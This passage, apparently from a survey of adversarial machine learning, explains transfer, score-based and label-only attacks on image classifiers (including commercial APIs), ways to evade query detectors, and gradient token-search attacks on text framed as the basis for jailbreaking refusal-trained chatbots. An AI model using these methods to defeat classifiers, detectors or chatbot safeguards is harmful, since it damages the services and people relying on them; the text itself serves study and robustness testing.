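The evidence is less clear for large networks. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five ImageNet networks and found that untargeted attacks transferred well, even though the cosine between the networks' gradients was close to zero for most images. The gradients may still have been somewhat aligned. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a value can look like zero and be well above chance. The attacks also changed pixels by about 23 brightness steps (root mean square), which is far enough that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide.

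Liu and colleagues point instead to the networks' decision boundaries. They moved one photograph along VGG-16's gradient and along a random perpendicular direction, and mapped where each of the five networks, including VGG-16, stopped recognising it. The five boundaries nearly coincided, and every network failed sooner along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. The map covers only one plane around one image, so it illustrates the explanation more than it proves it.

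### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only the target's labels and has no large training set. Their attack goes as follows.

1. The attacker collects a small seed set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. The attacker sends them to the target and records the labels.
3. The attacker trains a surrogate on these labels, choosing a design that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
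4. The attacker creates a new input from each existing one by computing x + λ × sign(∇ₓF_c(x)). Here c is the class that the target gave to x, F_c is the surrogate's output for that class, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1.
5. The attacker gets the target's labels for the new inputs, retrains the surrogate on the larger set, and repeats the process for several rounds.
6. The attacker runs an ordinary gradient attack, such as FGSM, on the finished surrogate and sends the results to the target.

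Step 4 is called Jacobian-based augmentation, after the matrix that holds the gradient of every output. Like FGSM, it moves inputs in a direction where the surrogate's output changes quickly, but it does this to choose queries. The target's labels for these inputs give more information about where its boundary lies. Papernot and colleagues first tried labelling random noise, but the surrogates failed to learn from it.

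The attack therefore uses the surrogate's gradients twice, to choose the queries and to alter the final images. The target doesn't need to have gradients. One neural-network surrogate matched 86% of the labels from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up similar training images, but a similar surrogate matched only 61% of the labels from a decision tree.

Each round doubles the number of labelled inputs, so 100 seeds become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To save queries, the attacker can create new inputs from only 400 randomly chosen ones in each round after the third, which reduces the total after six rounds to 2,000.

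The surrogate does not have to be accurate. Papernot and colleagues trained a surrogate for a model hosted by MetaMind, a deep-learning service, using 150 images from the MNIST test set as seeds. The surrogate classified only 81.20% of the remaining test images correctly, but the target misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it. When they used 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad as seeds instead, the surrogate's accuracy fell to 67.00%, but the target still misclassified 78.72% of the examples.

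### The models at MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on models hosted by Amazon and Google, using both neural networks and logistic regression as surrogates. Every attack in the table used FGSM with ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. The query count for MetaMind comes from doubling a set of 150 seed inputs six times.

| Host of the target | Surrogate | Labels used | Examples the target misclassified |
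|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| Amazon | Neural network | 800 | 87.44% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | Neural network | 800 | 84.50% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 2,000 | 97.72% |

Papernot and colleagues attacked models they had created for the test, not ones the companies used in their own products. They opened accounts, uploaded MNIST and let each service train a digit classifier automatically. They didn't know the design or the weights, so this was a fair test of attacking a model without access to its internals, but the targets were simple. Amazon's was a logistic regression, which is close to the linear models on which FGSM works best. Google did not disclose its method. The Amazon and Google models reached only about 92% accuracy on unaltered digits and MetaMind's about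 95%, so the models would have misclassified some of the same images without any attack.

The perturbations were also large. An ε of 0.3 is about 77 of 255 brightness steps, nearly ten times the usual limit of 8. The results depend heavily on ε. Against a network that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, the transfer rate was 22% at ε = 0.25 and 85% at ε = 0.5.

A companion paper helps explain the very high rate at Amazon. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained several logistic regression models on separate parts of MNIST, and over 94% of the adversarial examples made for one model also fooled any other. A similar surrogate trained on independently labelled digits might therefore have fooled Amazon's model about as often. The 800 queries saved the work of labelling. The neural network in their comparison was harder to fool with examples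 made on other types of model, misclassifying at most about 12% of them.

The surrogate attack also worked against defensive distillation. The distilled target had almost no usable gradient, but a surrogate trained on its labels had a normal one. Adversarial examples made with FGSM on the surrogate fooled the target at every distillation temperature Papernot and colleagues tried.

### Targeted attacks, ensembles and Clarifai

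Liu and colleagues moved from digits to ImageNet, using three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. Untargeted attacks needed only one surrogate. Depending on the pair of networks, the target misclassified between 61% and 95% of the altered images.

Targeted attacks almost never transferred to other networks. For each photograph, Liu and colleagues picked a target class far from the true one, and their optimiser made the surrogate assign that class every time. No other network assigned it to more than 4% of the images, and larger changes to the images did not improve transfer.

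An untargeted attack only has to move an image out of the region of its correct class, and that region's boundary is largely the same across the networks. The classes beyond the boundary vary much more from network to network, and a targeted attack has to reach one particular class out of 1,000 there. Along VGG-16's gradient from one photograph of a fish, all three ResNets first changed their label to "orange", but further out even the ResNets gave different labels. *S⁴ST* (2024), a later paper on targeted transfer, describes a related difficulty in which the surrogate's confidence in the chosen class soon approaches 100% and the gradient shrinks, by which time the attack has overfitted to features that other models do not share. Transforming the image during the attack reduces this overfitting.

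Liu and colleagues' solution was to attack several surrogates at once. They averaged the networks' probabilities for the target class and minimised the negative logarithm of the average. Suppose four surrogates give the target class probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The average is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39, even though one network is almost completely fooled. If all four give 0.6, the loss is 0.51. The loss is therefore lower for a change that works moderately well on every network than for one that works on only one, and the first kind is more likely to work on a fifth network.

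They tested this by leaving out each network in turn and attacking the other four. The network left out assigned the target class to 38% to 46% of the images when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The rates may have been highest for the ResNets because the four attacked networks still included the other two ResNets. With untargeted attacks on the same kind of ensemble, the network left out classified at most 6% of the images correctly.

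Liu and colleagues also attacked a more realistic target, an image classification model sold by the company Clarifai. They had not trained the model, did not know its design or training data, and did not query it to build their surrogates. Because Clarifai used a different set of labels, the researchers judged by eye whether its answers fitted the picture or the target class.

| Targeted examples made on | Labels unrelated to the picture | Labels close to the target class |
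|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks together | 76% | 18% |

In one case the picture showed rose hips and the target class was "stupa", a Buddhist monument. Clarifai's labels for the altered image included "Buddha" and "temple". Targeted transfer to an unfamiliar commercial model was therefore possible, although it failed for most images.

The two rows are hard to compare directly because the ensemble's images were changed more, by about 31 brightness steps per pixel compared with 24. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, warn that one attack may transfer better than another just because it alters the image more. They recommend clipping every attack's output to the same ℓ∞ limit, then rounding pixels to whole brightness steps, as ordinary image files do. However, Liu and colleagues found that larger changes alone did not make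 target labels transfer between their own networks, so the ensemble probably accounts for much of the gain at Clarifai.

### The need for a good surrogate, and a defence

The main objection to transfer attacks is that the attacker needs a surrogate that resembles the target, and data to build it. The attack using trackpad digits partly addresses this, but digits are an easy case. For a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, Papernot and colleagues started with 500 or 1,000 seed images and doubled the set six times, which required 32,000 or 64,000 queries. The transfer rate at ε = 0.3 was between 64% and 69%, against a target they had trained themselves. Liu and colleagues avoided the queries by using public networks as surrogates, which helps only where someone has published a model for a similar task.

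Later researchers tried to make imperfect surrogates more useful for attacks. *Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries* (2022) uses a small number of queries to bring the surrogate's gradients closer to the target's. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) adjusts the surrogate to agree with other models, which flattens its loss surface and makes attacks on it transfer better. With these methods, the surrogate doesn't have to match the target as closely, but the attacker still has to start with a model that does roughly the same job.

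Developers can also train the target model to resist transferred examples. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) began with a flaw in ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet, which used single-step attacks to save time. The table gives error rates for the Inception ResNet v2 network with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/256.

| Training | Unaltered images | White-box single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
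|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial, on its own examples | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

In the middle row, the transferred attack causes more errors than the white-box one, a sign of gradient masking. Training had curved the network's loss near each image, so the gradient was a poor guide for the attacker. When Tramèr and colleagues took a small random step before computing the gradient, the white-box error rose from 21.4% to 37.5%.

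Ensemble adversarial training adds examples computed on other, fixed networks to the training data. The network in training cannot weaken those examples by distorting its own gradient, so it has to learn to classify them. Tramèr and colleagues tested the trained network with attacks computed on networks they had not used to make the training examples. The strongest of these attacks raised the error rate only about 7 percentage points above the rate on unaltered images. Attacks computed on those networks together were no stronger than attacks computed on one at a time, unlike in Liu and colleagues' targeted tests. Single-step attacks transferred best, although multi-step attacks are stronger when the attacker has the weights.

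The defended network also ranked first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3% accuracy against attacks by people who could not query it. But multi-step white-box attacks, which use full access to the network, still fooled ensemble-trained networks about as often as networks with ordinary adversarial training. The supporting theory covers only future attacks that are not much stronger on average than those used in training.

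Tramèr and colleagues did not test attackers who query the defended model. They note that if a target returns its confidence values, an attacker could estimate the target's gradient from queries and would not need a surrogate.

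## Attacks that use only a model's scores or labels, 2017 to 2020

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers developed attacks that use only a model's scores or labels and need no surrogate model. An attacker who sees scores can estimate the target model's gradient from queries. Labels reveal less, because most small changes to an image don't change its label. Later attacks mostly improved on earlier ones by using fewer queries.

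### ZOO: estimating the gradient pixel by pixel

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to score-based access. The original attack needs the network's logits and gradient, neither of which an API returns.

The Carlini-Wagner loss depends only on the gap between two logits, which ZOO replaces with the gap between the logarithms of the two corresponding probabilities. The two gaps are equal because each log-probability is its logit minus the same constant. For example, the softmax function turns logits of 6, 4 and 1 into probabilities of about 0.876, 0.119 and 0.006, and the logarithms of the largest and smallest probabilities differ by 5, as do their logits. An attacker can therefore compute this loss without the logits if an API returns complete, unrounded probabilities.

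The gradient costs far more. To estimate its entry for pixel value i, the attacker queries the model with that value raised by a small amount h, queries again with it lowered by h, and computes

ĝᵢ = (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / 2h,

where f is the loss and eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries. For the 299 by 299 images that the Inception-v3 network accepts, it takes 536,406, and an iterated attack needs many gradients.

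In each round, ZOO picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, and updates only those values, so it never computes a full gradient. On ImageNet, it also searches for a coarse 32 by 32 pattern of changes and enlarges it to fit the image, which cuts the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. For difficult images, it later switches to finer patterns of 64 by 64 and 128 by 128, and concentrates on regions where it has already made large changes.

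The table gives the success rate and average ℓ2 size of the change for each attack.

| Dataset and goal | Carlini-Wagner with the target's weights | ZOO | Carlini-Wagner on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100%, 1.48 | 100%, 1.50 | 33.3%, 3.61 |
| MNIST, targeted | 100%, 2.01 | 98.9%, 1.99 | 26.7%, 5.27 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100%, 0.18 | 100%, 0.20 | 25.3%, 2.97 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100%, 0.38 | 96.8%, 0.40 | 5.3%, 5.74 |
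| ImageNet, untargeted | 100%, 0.37 | 88.9%, 1.20 | Not tested |

On small images, ZOO nearly matched the white-box attack. Its comparison with the surrogate attack is less fair because the query budgets were very different. Training the surrogate took about 4,800 labels, from a set of 150 images doubled five times, and the same surrogate was used for every attack. ZOO could use up to 256,000 queries on a single CIFAR-10 image for each value of the constant c, and it tried up to nine values.

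On ImageNet, Chen, Zhang and colleagues stopped each untargeted attack after 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, which is fewer than estimating one full gradient would take. They reported one targeted attack, which changed the model's label for an image from "bagel" to "grand piano". They had chosen a difficult image, and the attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

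All of these targets ran on the researchers' own machines, which matters because h was only 0.0001 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, or about a fortieth of one brightness step. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so with a service that accepts only those files, the change would be rounded away and both queries would return the same score.

### NES: estimating the gradient from random noise

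Changing the whole image at once takes far fewer queries than changing individual pixels. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker draws an image u of random noise, queries the model at x + σu and x − σu, and uses the difference in scores to estimate the slope in the direction of u. With m such pairs, the estimated gradient is

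ĝ = (1/2σm) × Σ (F(x + σuⱼ) − F(x − σuⱼ)) uⱼ,

where F is the score for the target class and σ sets the strength of the noise. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step using the signs of ĝ.

Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per step, two for each of 25 random directions. In 268,203 dimensions, the resulting estimate has a cosine similarity with the true gradient of only about √(25/268,203), or 0.01. The attack still works because it takes many steps, each slightly better than random. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, about 13 brightness levels, it succeeded for 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

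They also attacked the same network when it returned only its top label and that label's probability. This attack starts from a picture of the target class, because the network's reply to the original image wouldn't include the target class's probability. It then alternates between moving every pixel closer to the original image and raising the target class's probability, while keeping the target class as the top label.

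With labels alone, the attacker has to construct a score. The attack builds one by adding slight random noise to the image 50 times and counting how often the model still returns the target label. An image well inside the class keeps its label under noise more often than one near the edge. Each of the 50 measurements in a gradient estimate takes 50 queries, so one step takes 2,500.

| What a query returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image | Time per image |
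|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 | 6 minutes |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 | 28 minutes |
| Top label alone | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 25 hours |

The last two columns are calculated from the price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries that Ilyas and colleagues quote for Clarifai, ignoring its free allowance, and Google's limit of 1,800 requests per minute. Without scores, an attack using this method went from cheap to so expensive that few people would pay for it.

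Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. It returned a varying number of labels with confidence scores that did not behave like probabilities, and nobody outside Google had a full list of the possible labels. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and produced a picture that looked like a group of skiers but that Google labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The change was large, at up to 25.5 brightness steps per pixel, and they described only this example. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the attack took about 170 gradient steps and 20,000 queries.

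### Square Attack and AutoAttack

ZOO and NES depend on how the score changes very close to the image, so gradient masking can defeat them too. If a defence makes the loss flat around each image, every estimated slope is near zero. Brendel and colleagues also point out that adding randomness to the model obscures the small score differences these attacks measure.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating gradients. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) describe the ℓ∞ version in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering every colour channel by the full limit ε. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour channel inside it up or down by 2ε, and clips the result to the limit. It keeps the square if the new image lowers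 the model's margin for the correct class, and otherwise discards it and tries another.

The shift of 2ε keeps each changed pixel at the limit. A pixel that was ε darker than the original becomes ε brighter, and clipping returns a pixel that was already ε brighter to its previous value. The attack therefore tries large, visible changes rather than tiny ones, and a flat region around the original image does not stop it. Squares also work well against convolutional networks, which respond strongly to solid patches of changed colour.

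Andriushchenko and colleagues report that untargeted Square Attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average on ImageNet than the best recent ℓ∞ attack. They also report higher success rates than white-box attacks on some standard benchmarks. Mahmood and Rathbun more cautiously describe its success on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as similar to that of PGD, even though Square Attack lacks the gradient access that PGD has.

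Two of Square Attack's developers, Croce and Hein, included it in AutoAttack in 2020. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest successful change. If a defence masks its gradients, these three may all fail and make the model look robust. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can still find errors, and any image that it alone breaks is a sign of masking.

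Square Attack can show that a defence is weak, but its failure doesn't show that the defence is robust. It may have run out of queries, or rounding may have turned every score into exactly 0 or 1, so that the search can't tell which squares help. AutoAttack uses the same attacks on every defence, so it doesn't replace an adaptive attack designed for a particular one.

### The Boundary Attack

Most attacks start from the original image and increase the change until the model makes a mistake. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and makes it steadily more like the original. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, and a targeted attack starts from a real picture of the target class. The attack then repeats these steps:

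1. It moves the image a short way in a random direction, then adjusts it so that its distance from the original stays the same.
2. It queries the model. If the model still gives a wrong label, the attack moves the image slightly towards the original and queries again.
3. It keeps the new image if the label is still wrong, and otherwise goes back to the previous one.

The attack adjusts the length of its sideways moves according to how many leave the image misclassified. Up close, the decision boundary is nearly flat, so about half of short sideways moves should do so. If far fewer do, the moves are long enough for the boundary's curvature to affect the results, and the attack shortens them. It also shortens the inward moves as the image approaches the original, and stops when their length is almost zero.

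The table gives the median squared ℓ2 change per pixel value in untargeted attacks. A lower value means a stronger attack. The last three columns show results for ImageNet networks.

| Attack | MNIST (× 10⁻³) | CIFAR-10 (× 10⁻⁶) | VGG-19 (× 10⁻⁷) | ResNet-50 (× 10⁻⁷) | Inception-v3 (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | 4.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
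| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

Using only a model's labels, the Boundary Attack found smaller input changes than Carlini-Wagner in untargeted attacks on every network except the MNIST one, so Carlini-Wagner at its default settings was not finding the smallest possible changes. In targeted attacks, Carlini-Wagner found smaller changes on all three networks tested, by 10% on CIFAR-10 and by over 40% on VGG-19.

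The Boundary Attack used only the model's labels, so it needed far more queries than attacks that used gradients. On ResNet-50, DeepFool took about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations per image, and Carlini-Wagner took 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack took 1.2 million predictions per image, which would take about 11 hours at 1,800 requests per minute.

An attacker could stop much sooner. The final change on ResNet-50 has a root mean square of about 0.0003 per pixel value, or a twelfth of a brightness step, so an ordinary image file couldn't store most of it. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started with a picture of a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only a cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

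The attack still worked against defensive distillation, which masks a network's gradients, while FGSM failed on both the distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On MNIST, distillation raised the squared change to the images only from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³. On CIFAR-10, the change more than doubled, from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the altered images were still extremely close to the originals.

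Brendel and colleagues then tried two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises over 500 brands and one that recognises over 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the top name. They counted the attack as a success if the model named a different brand or celebrity, or returned no name.

These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. A few images, such as ones with the Shell and SAP logos, needed only tiny changes, but most needed a squared change of 10⁻³ to 10⁻². That is 8 to 25 brightness steps per pixel value, enough to leave faint noise in some of the pictures. Brendel and colleagues show five examples for each model and give no success rate or query count, so the test proves that the attack can work on a commercial service but not how often it does.

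### HopSkipJump: a gradient direction from labels

The Boundary Attack discards random moves that fail. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, uses information from both failed and successful moves. Each of its rounds has three stages.

1. **Finding the boundary.** The attack draws a line from its current misclassified image to the original and tests the midpoint. It keeps the half of the line on which the label changes and repeats. By its stopping rule for ℓ2 attacks, this takes about 18 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 26 on an ImageNet one.
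2. **Estimating the direction.** The attack makes many tiny random changes to the image at the boundary. It gives each change a weight of +1 if the model is still wrong and −1 if it is right again, then averages the weighted changes. The average points roughly along the gradient, away from the correct class.
3. **Choosing the step size.** The attack moves in that direction, and halves the step until the new image is misclassified. The next round starts from there.

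The second stage uses 100 queries in the first round and 100√t in round t, so the estimates improve as the image gets closer to the original.

A short calculation gives the accuracy of these estimates when the boundary is flat and the image lies exactly on it. Suppose each random change u has d components of typical size 1. One of them lies along the true gradient, and the label reveals whether it is positive or negative. Multiplying u by its weight of +1 or −1 makes this component positive every time, with an average of √(2/π), or about 0.8. Over B queries it adds up to about 0.8B. The other components are positive as often as negative and mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √(Bd) in all other directions. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

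1/√(1 + πd/(2B)).

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) gives a more general formula for models with noisy outputs, which reduces to this one when there is no noise. The values below are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment.

| Image | Values (d) | Cosine with 100 queries | Queries for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 0.14 | About 1,600 |
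| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 0.02 | About 79,000 |

A score would not improve these estimates much. If the attacker could see how far and in which direction each of the 100 changes moved the score, the cosines would be about 0.18 and 0.026. At the boundary, a label therefore gives about 80% of the accuracy of a score. But unlike a score, which is informative anywhere, a label is useful only at the boundary, so the attacker has to use queries to return there in every round.

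### How close HopSkipJump came to white-box attacks

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack at fixed query budgets. The table shows median ℓ2 distances for ResNets, with the Boundary Attack's result before HopSkipJump's.

| Dataset and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 2.78 / 0.56 | 2.34 / 0.21 | 0.27 / 0.13 |
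| CIFAR-10, targeted | 7.83 / 2.53 | 5.91 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 36.86 / 9.75 | 31.95 / 2.30 | 2.71 / 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 87.49 / 71.99 | 82.91 / 38.79 | 40.92 / 10.95 |

HopSkipJump's advantage is greatest at small query budgets, which matter most for a paid API. With 1,000 queries, it fooled a CIFAR-10 network on about 70% of images using ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 8/255. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well.

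The HopSkipJump paper also compared its attack with white-box attacks. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner reached an average ℓ2 distance of 0.33, and HopSkipJump reached a similar distance with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. The comparison slightly favours HopSkipJump, because its figures are medians, while Carlini-Wagner's is an average, which a few difficult images can raise. Still, on small images, an attacker with only labels could do about as well as one with the weights by making several thousand queries.

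On ImageNet, targeted Carlini-Wagner reached an average distance of 0.96, and targeted HopSkipJump did not come close within 25,000 queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report "comparable performance" on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but they compare untargeted HopSkipJump with the targeted white-box attacks, and an untargeted attack has a much easier goal.

Brendel and colleagues' result for the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack on ResNet-50 converts to a median ℓ2 distance of about 0.18, less than a quarter of the 0.84 that HopSkipJump reached with 20,000 queries. The two papers used different test images, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the gap is too large to call the attacks equal.

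On defended MNIST networks, HopSkipJump often did as well as white-box attacks. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, it fooled a distilled network on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Against an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, it succeeded only 11.0% of the time with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for BIM, a white-box attack. The gap probably reflects a weak BIM run and not gradient masking, since HopSkipJump left the network with 87.58% accuracy, close to the figure for the best white-box attacks.

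Chen, Jordan and Wainwright recommend HopSkipJump as a first test for new defences because it needs no knowledge of how the defence works. The CleverHans and Foolbox libraries added it. Counterfit, a command-line tool that Microsoft released in 2021, put a common interface around attacks from existing libraries so that security staff could run them without writing attack code.

### Noisy labels

The label-only attacks available by 2019 were no more robust than other attacks to randomness in the model, although Brendel and colleagues had hoped they would be. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced 5% of an MNIST classifier's answers with random wrong labels, HopSkipJump's median distance, scaled for image size, rose from 0.006 to 0.022. With 10% wrong labels, it rose to 0.036. The Boundary Attack failed in a similar way.

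The search for the boundary is especially sensitive to wrong labels. It takes about 15 queries on an MNIST image, so if 5% of the labels are wrong, more than half of all searches receive at least one wrong label. One wrong label can send the search to the wrong part of the line, and the attack then estimates a direction far from the boundary, where nearly all the labels are the same.

Repeating each query three times and taking the majority label reduced the distance to 0.007 at 5% noise, but only to 0.013 at 10%. PopSkipJump, the attack that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues designed for noisy models, estimates the noise during the search and takes as many samples as that noise requires. Its median distance was 0.006 at both noise levels.

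The PopSkipJump paper also tested its attack against defences that rely on randomness, including random cropping and resizing, added noise, and randomly switching off units. The changes PopSkipJump found were about as small as those HopSkipJump found on undefended networks. PopSkipJump could need a million queries at high noise levels, so the defences increased the number of queries required without making the model more robust. A tester who ran only HopSkipJump would have wrongly concluded that the defences had made the model more robust.

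### Rate limits and query detectors

Since these attacks depend on queries, an operator can try to restrict queries instead of improving the model. A rate limit slows an attack but rarely stops one that needs only a few thousand queries. At 1,800 requests per minute, 5,000 queries take under three minutes. A limit is a serious obstacle only for the attacks that need the most queries, such as the label-only version of NES.

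Attack queries form a pattern that a detector can look for. In HopSkipJump's second stage, the ℓ2 size of each random change is the current distance to the original image divided by d, the number of values in the image. For an ImageNet image at a distance of 10, that is 0.00007, so the attack sends 100 nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes storing a compact code for each image an account submits and flagging the account when a new image is too close to many earlier ones.

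Attackers can evade such a detector by spreading their queries over many accounts, or by cropping, rotating or recolouring each image so that its code changes while the model's answer usually doesn't. They can also make the random changes larger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that HopSkipJump worked about equally well on noise-free networks when they made these changes several orders of magnitude larger, so the attack doesn't need near-identical queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023) describes attackers who use rejected queries to infer the detector's threshold, then choose changes just large enough to pass.

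Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggested that an operator could limit the number of queries near the model's decision boundary, or have the model answer "unknown" when its confidence is low, which would widen the boundary into a band. They did not test either defence, and both would sometimes deny an answer to honest users with ambiguous images.

Later attacks used fewer queries, which gave detectors less evidence. Mahmood and Rathbun cite SurFree, a label-only attack from late 2020 that needs 500 queries or fewer. Attackers can cut the number much further by combining queries with surrogate models. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack that used 20 surrogates to change Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91 of 100 images, while changing each pixel by at most 12 brightness steps. This was an easier goal than getting skiers labeled as a dog, but it took an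 average of only 2.9 queries per image, too few for a detector that looks for long runs of similar images.

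## Gradient search over text and its transfer to closed chatbots, 2018 to 2025

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 tokens for Llama 2). It converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the network uses in all later calculations. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding as easily as with respect to a pixel. Using that gradient is much harder, and it took researchers until 2023 to build a gradient attack on text that often worked against chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests.

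### Why small steps do not work on text

An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly and still have a valid image, but a slightly shifted embedding almost never matches any token in the vocabulary, so nobody can type it. Rounding to the nearest token usually undoes the change.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, a and b, and the current token sits at (0, 0). Near it, the loss changes by

−a − 2b + a² + 2b².

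The gradient at (0, 0) is (−1, −2), so the loss falls fastest in the direction (1, 2). A small step to (0.1, 0.2) would lower the loss by 0.41, but no token has that embedding, and the nearest token may well be the one at (0, 0).

The attacker therefore has to jump to another token's embedding, however far away it is. The gradient predicts a change of −a − 2b for each jump, and the attacker can calculate this prediction for the whole vocabulary without running the model again. It leaves out the squared terms, which matter more for longer jumps.

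| Candidate token | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | −6 | +6 |

The gradient ranks (2, 2) first, although that token raises the loss by 6. The best choice, (0.5, 0.5), lies in the same direction, but (2, 2) is four times as far away. Direction also matters. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which introduces a jailbreak method, derives a bound on how much a gradient-guided swap should help, and that bound weakens when the candidate tokens are poorly aligned with the gradient.

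An attacker can guard against such errors by using the gradient only to shortlist candidates. Running the model on the top two, (2, 2) and (0.5, 0.5), would show which is better.

### From HotFlip to AutoPrompt

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applied the linear prediction to single characters. It represented each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the alphabet. Replacing "a" with "b" changes two entries in that row, so the predicted change in loss is the gradient entry for "b" minus the entry for "a". One forward and one backward pass through the network give a prediction for every possible swap at every position. Without the gradient, the attacker would need a separate query for each swap.

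HotFlip attacked a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics and reads them character by character. The strongest version of the attack kept several partly altered texts at each stage and made further changes to the most promising ones. By changing at most 10% of the characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even counting only wrong answers given with 90% confidence. An attacker without the gradient, who tried random character changes, did much worse.

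The method found far fewer adversarial examples when it swapped whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues found them for only 2% of the sentences that a film-review classifier had labeled correctly. They allowed swaps only between words of similar meaning and the same part of speech, because changing "good" to "bad" also changes the correct label. The low rate is partly due to these restrictions, which a jailbreak doesn't have to follow.

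Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for triggers, short token sequences that would cause the same mistake when placed in front of any input, without changing the original text. Three added words cut one sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The team also tried projected gradient descent, the standard attack on images, but the linear prediction found triggers faster.

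Their triggers transferred well between small classifiers. In one test, single words found by using two models to disrupt judgements about whether one sentence follows from another were tried on a third model. For pairs where the second sentence did follow, the third model's accuracy fell by an average of 90 percentage points, slightly more than the accuracy of the two models used in the search. All three models shared the same training data, and the words matched known biases in it. Models trained on different data might not have made the same mistakes.

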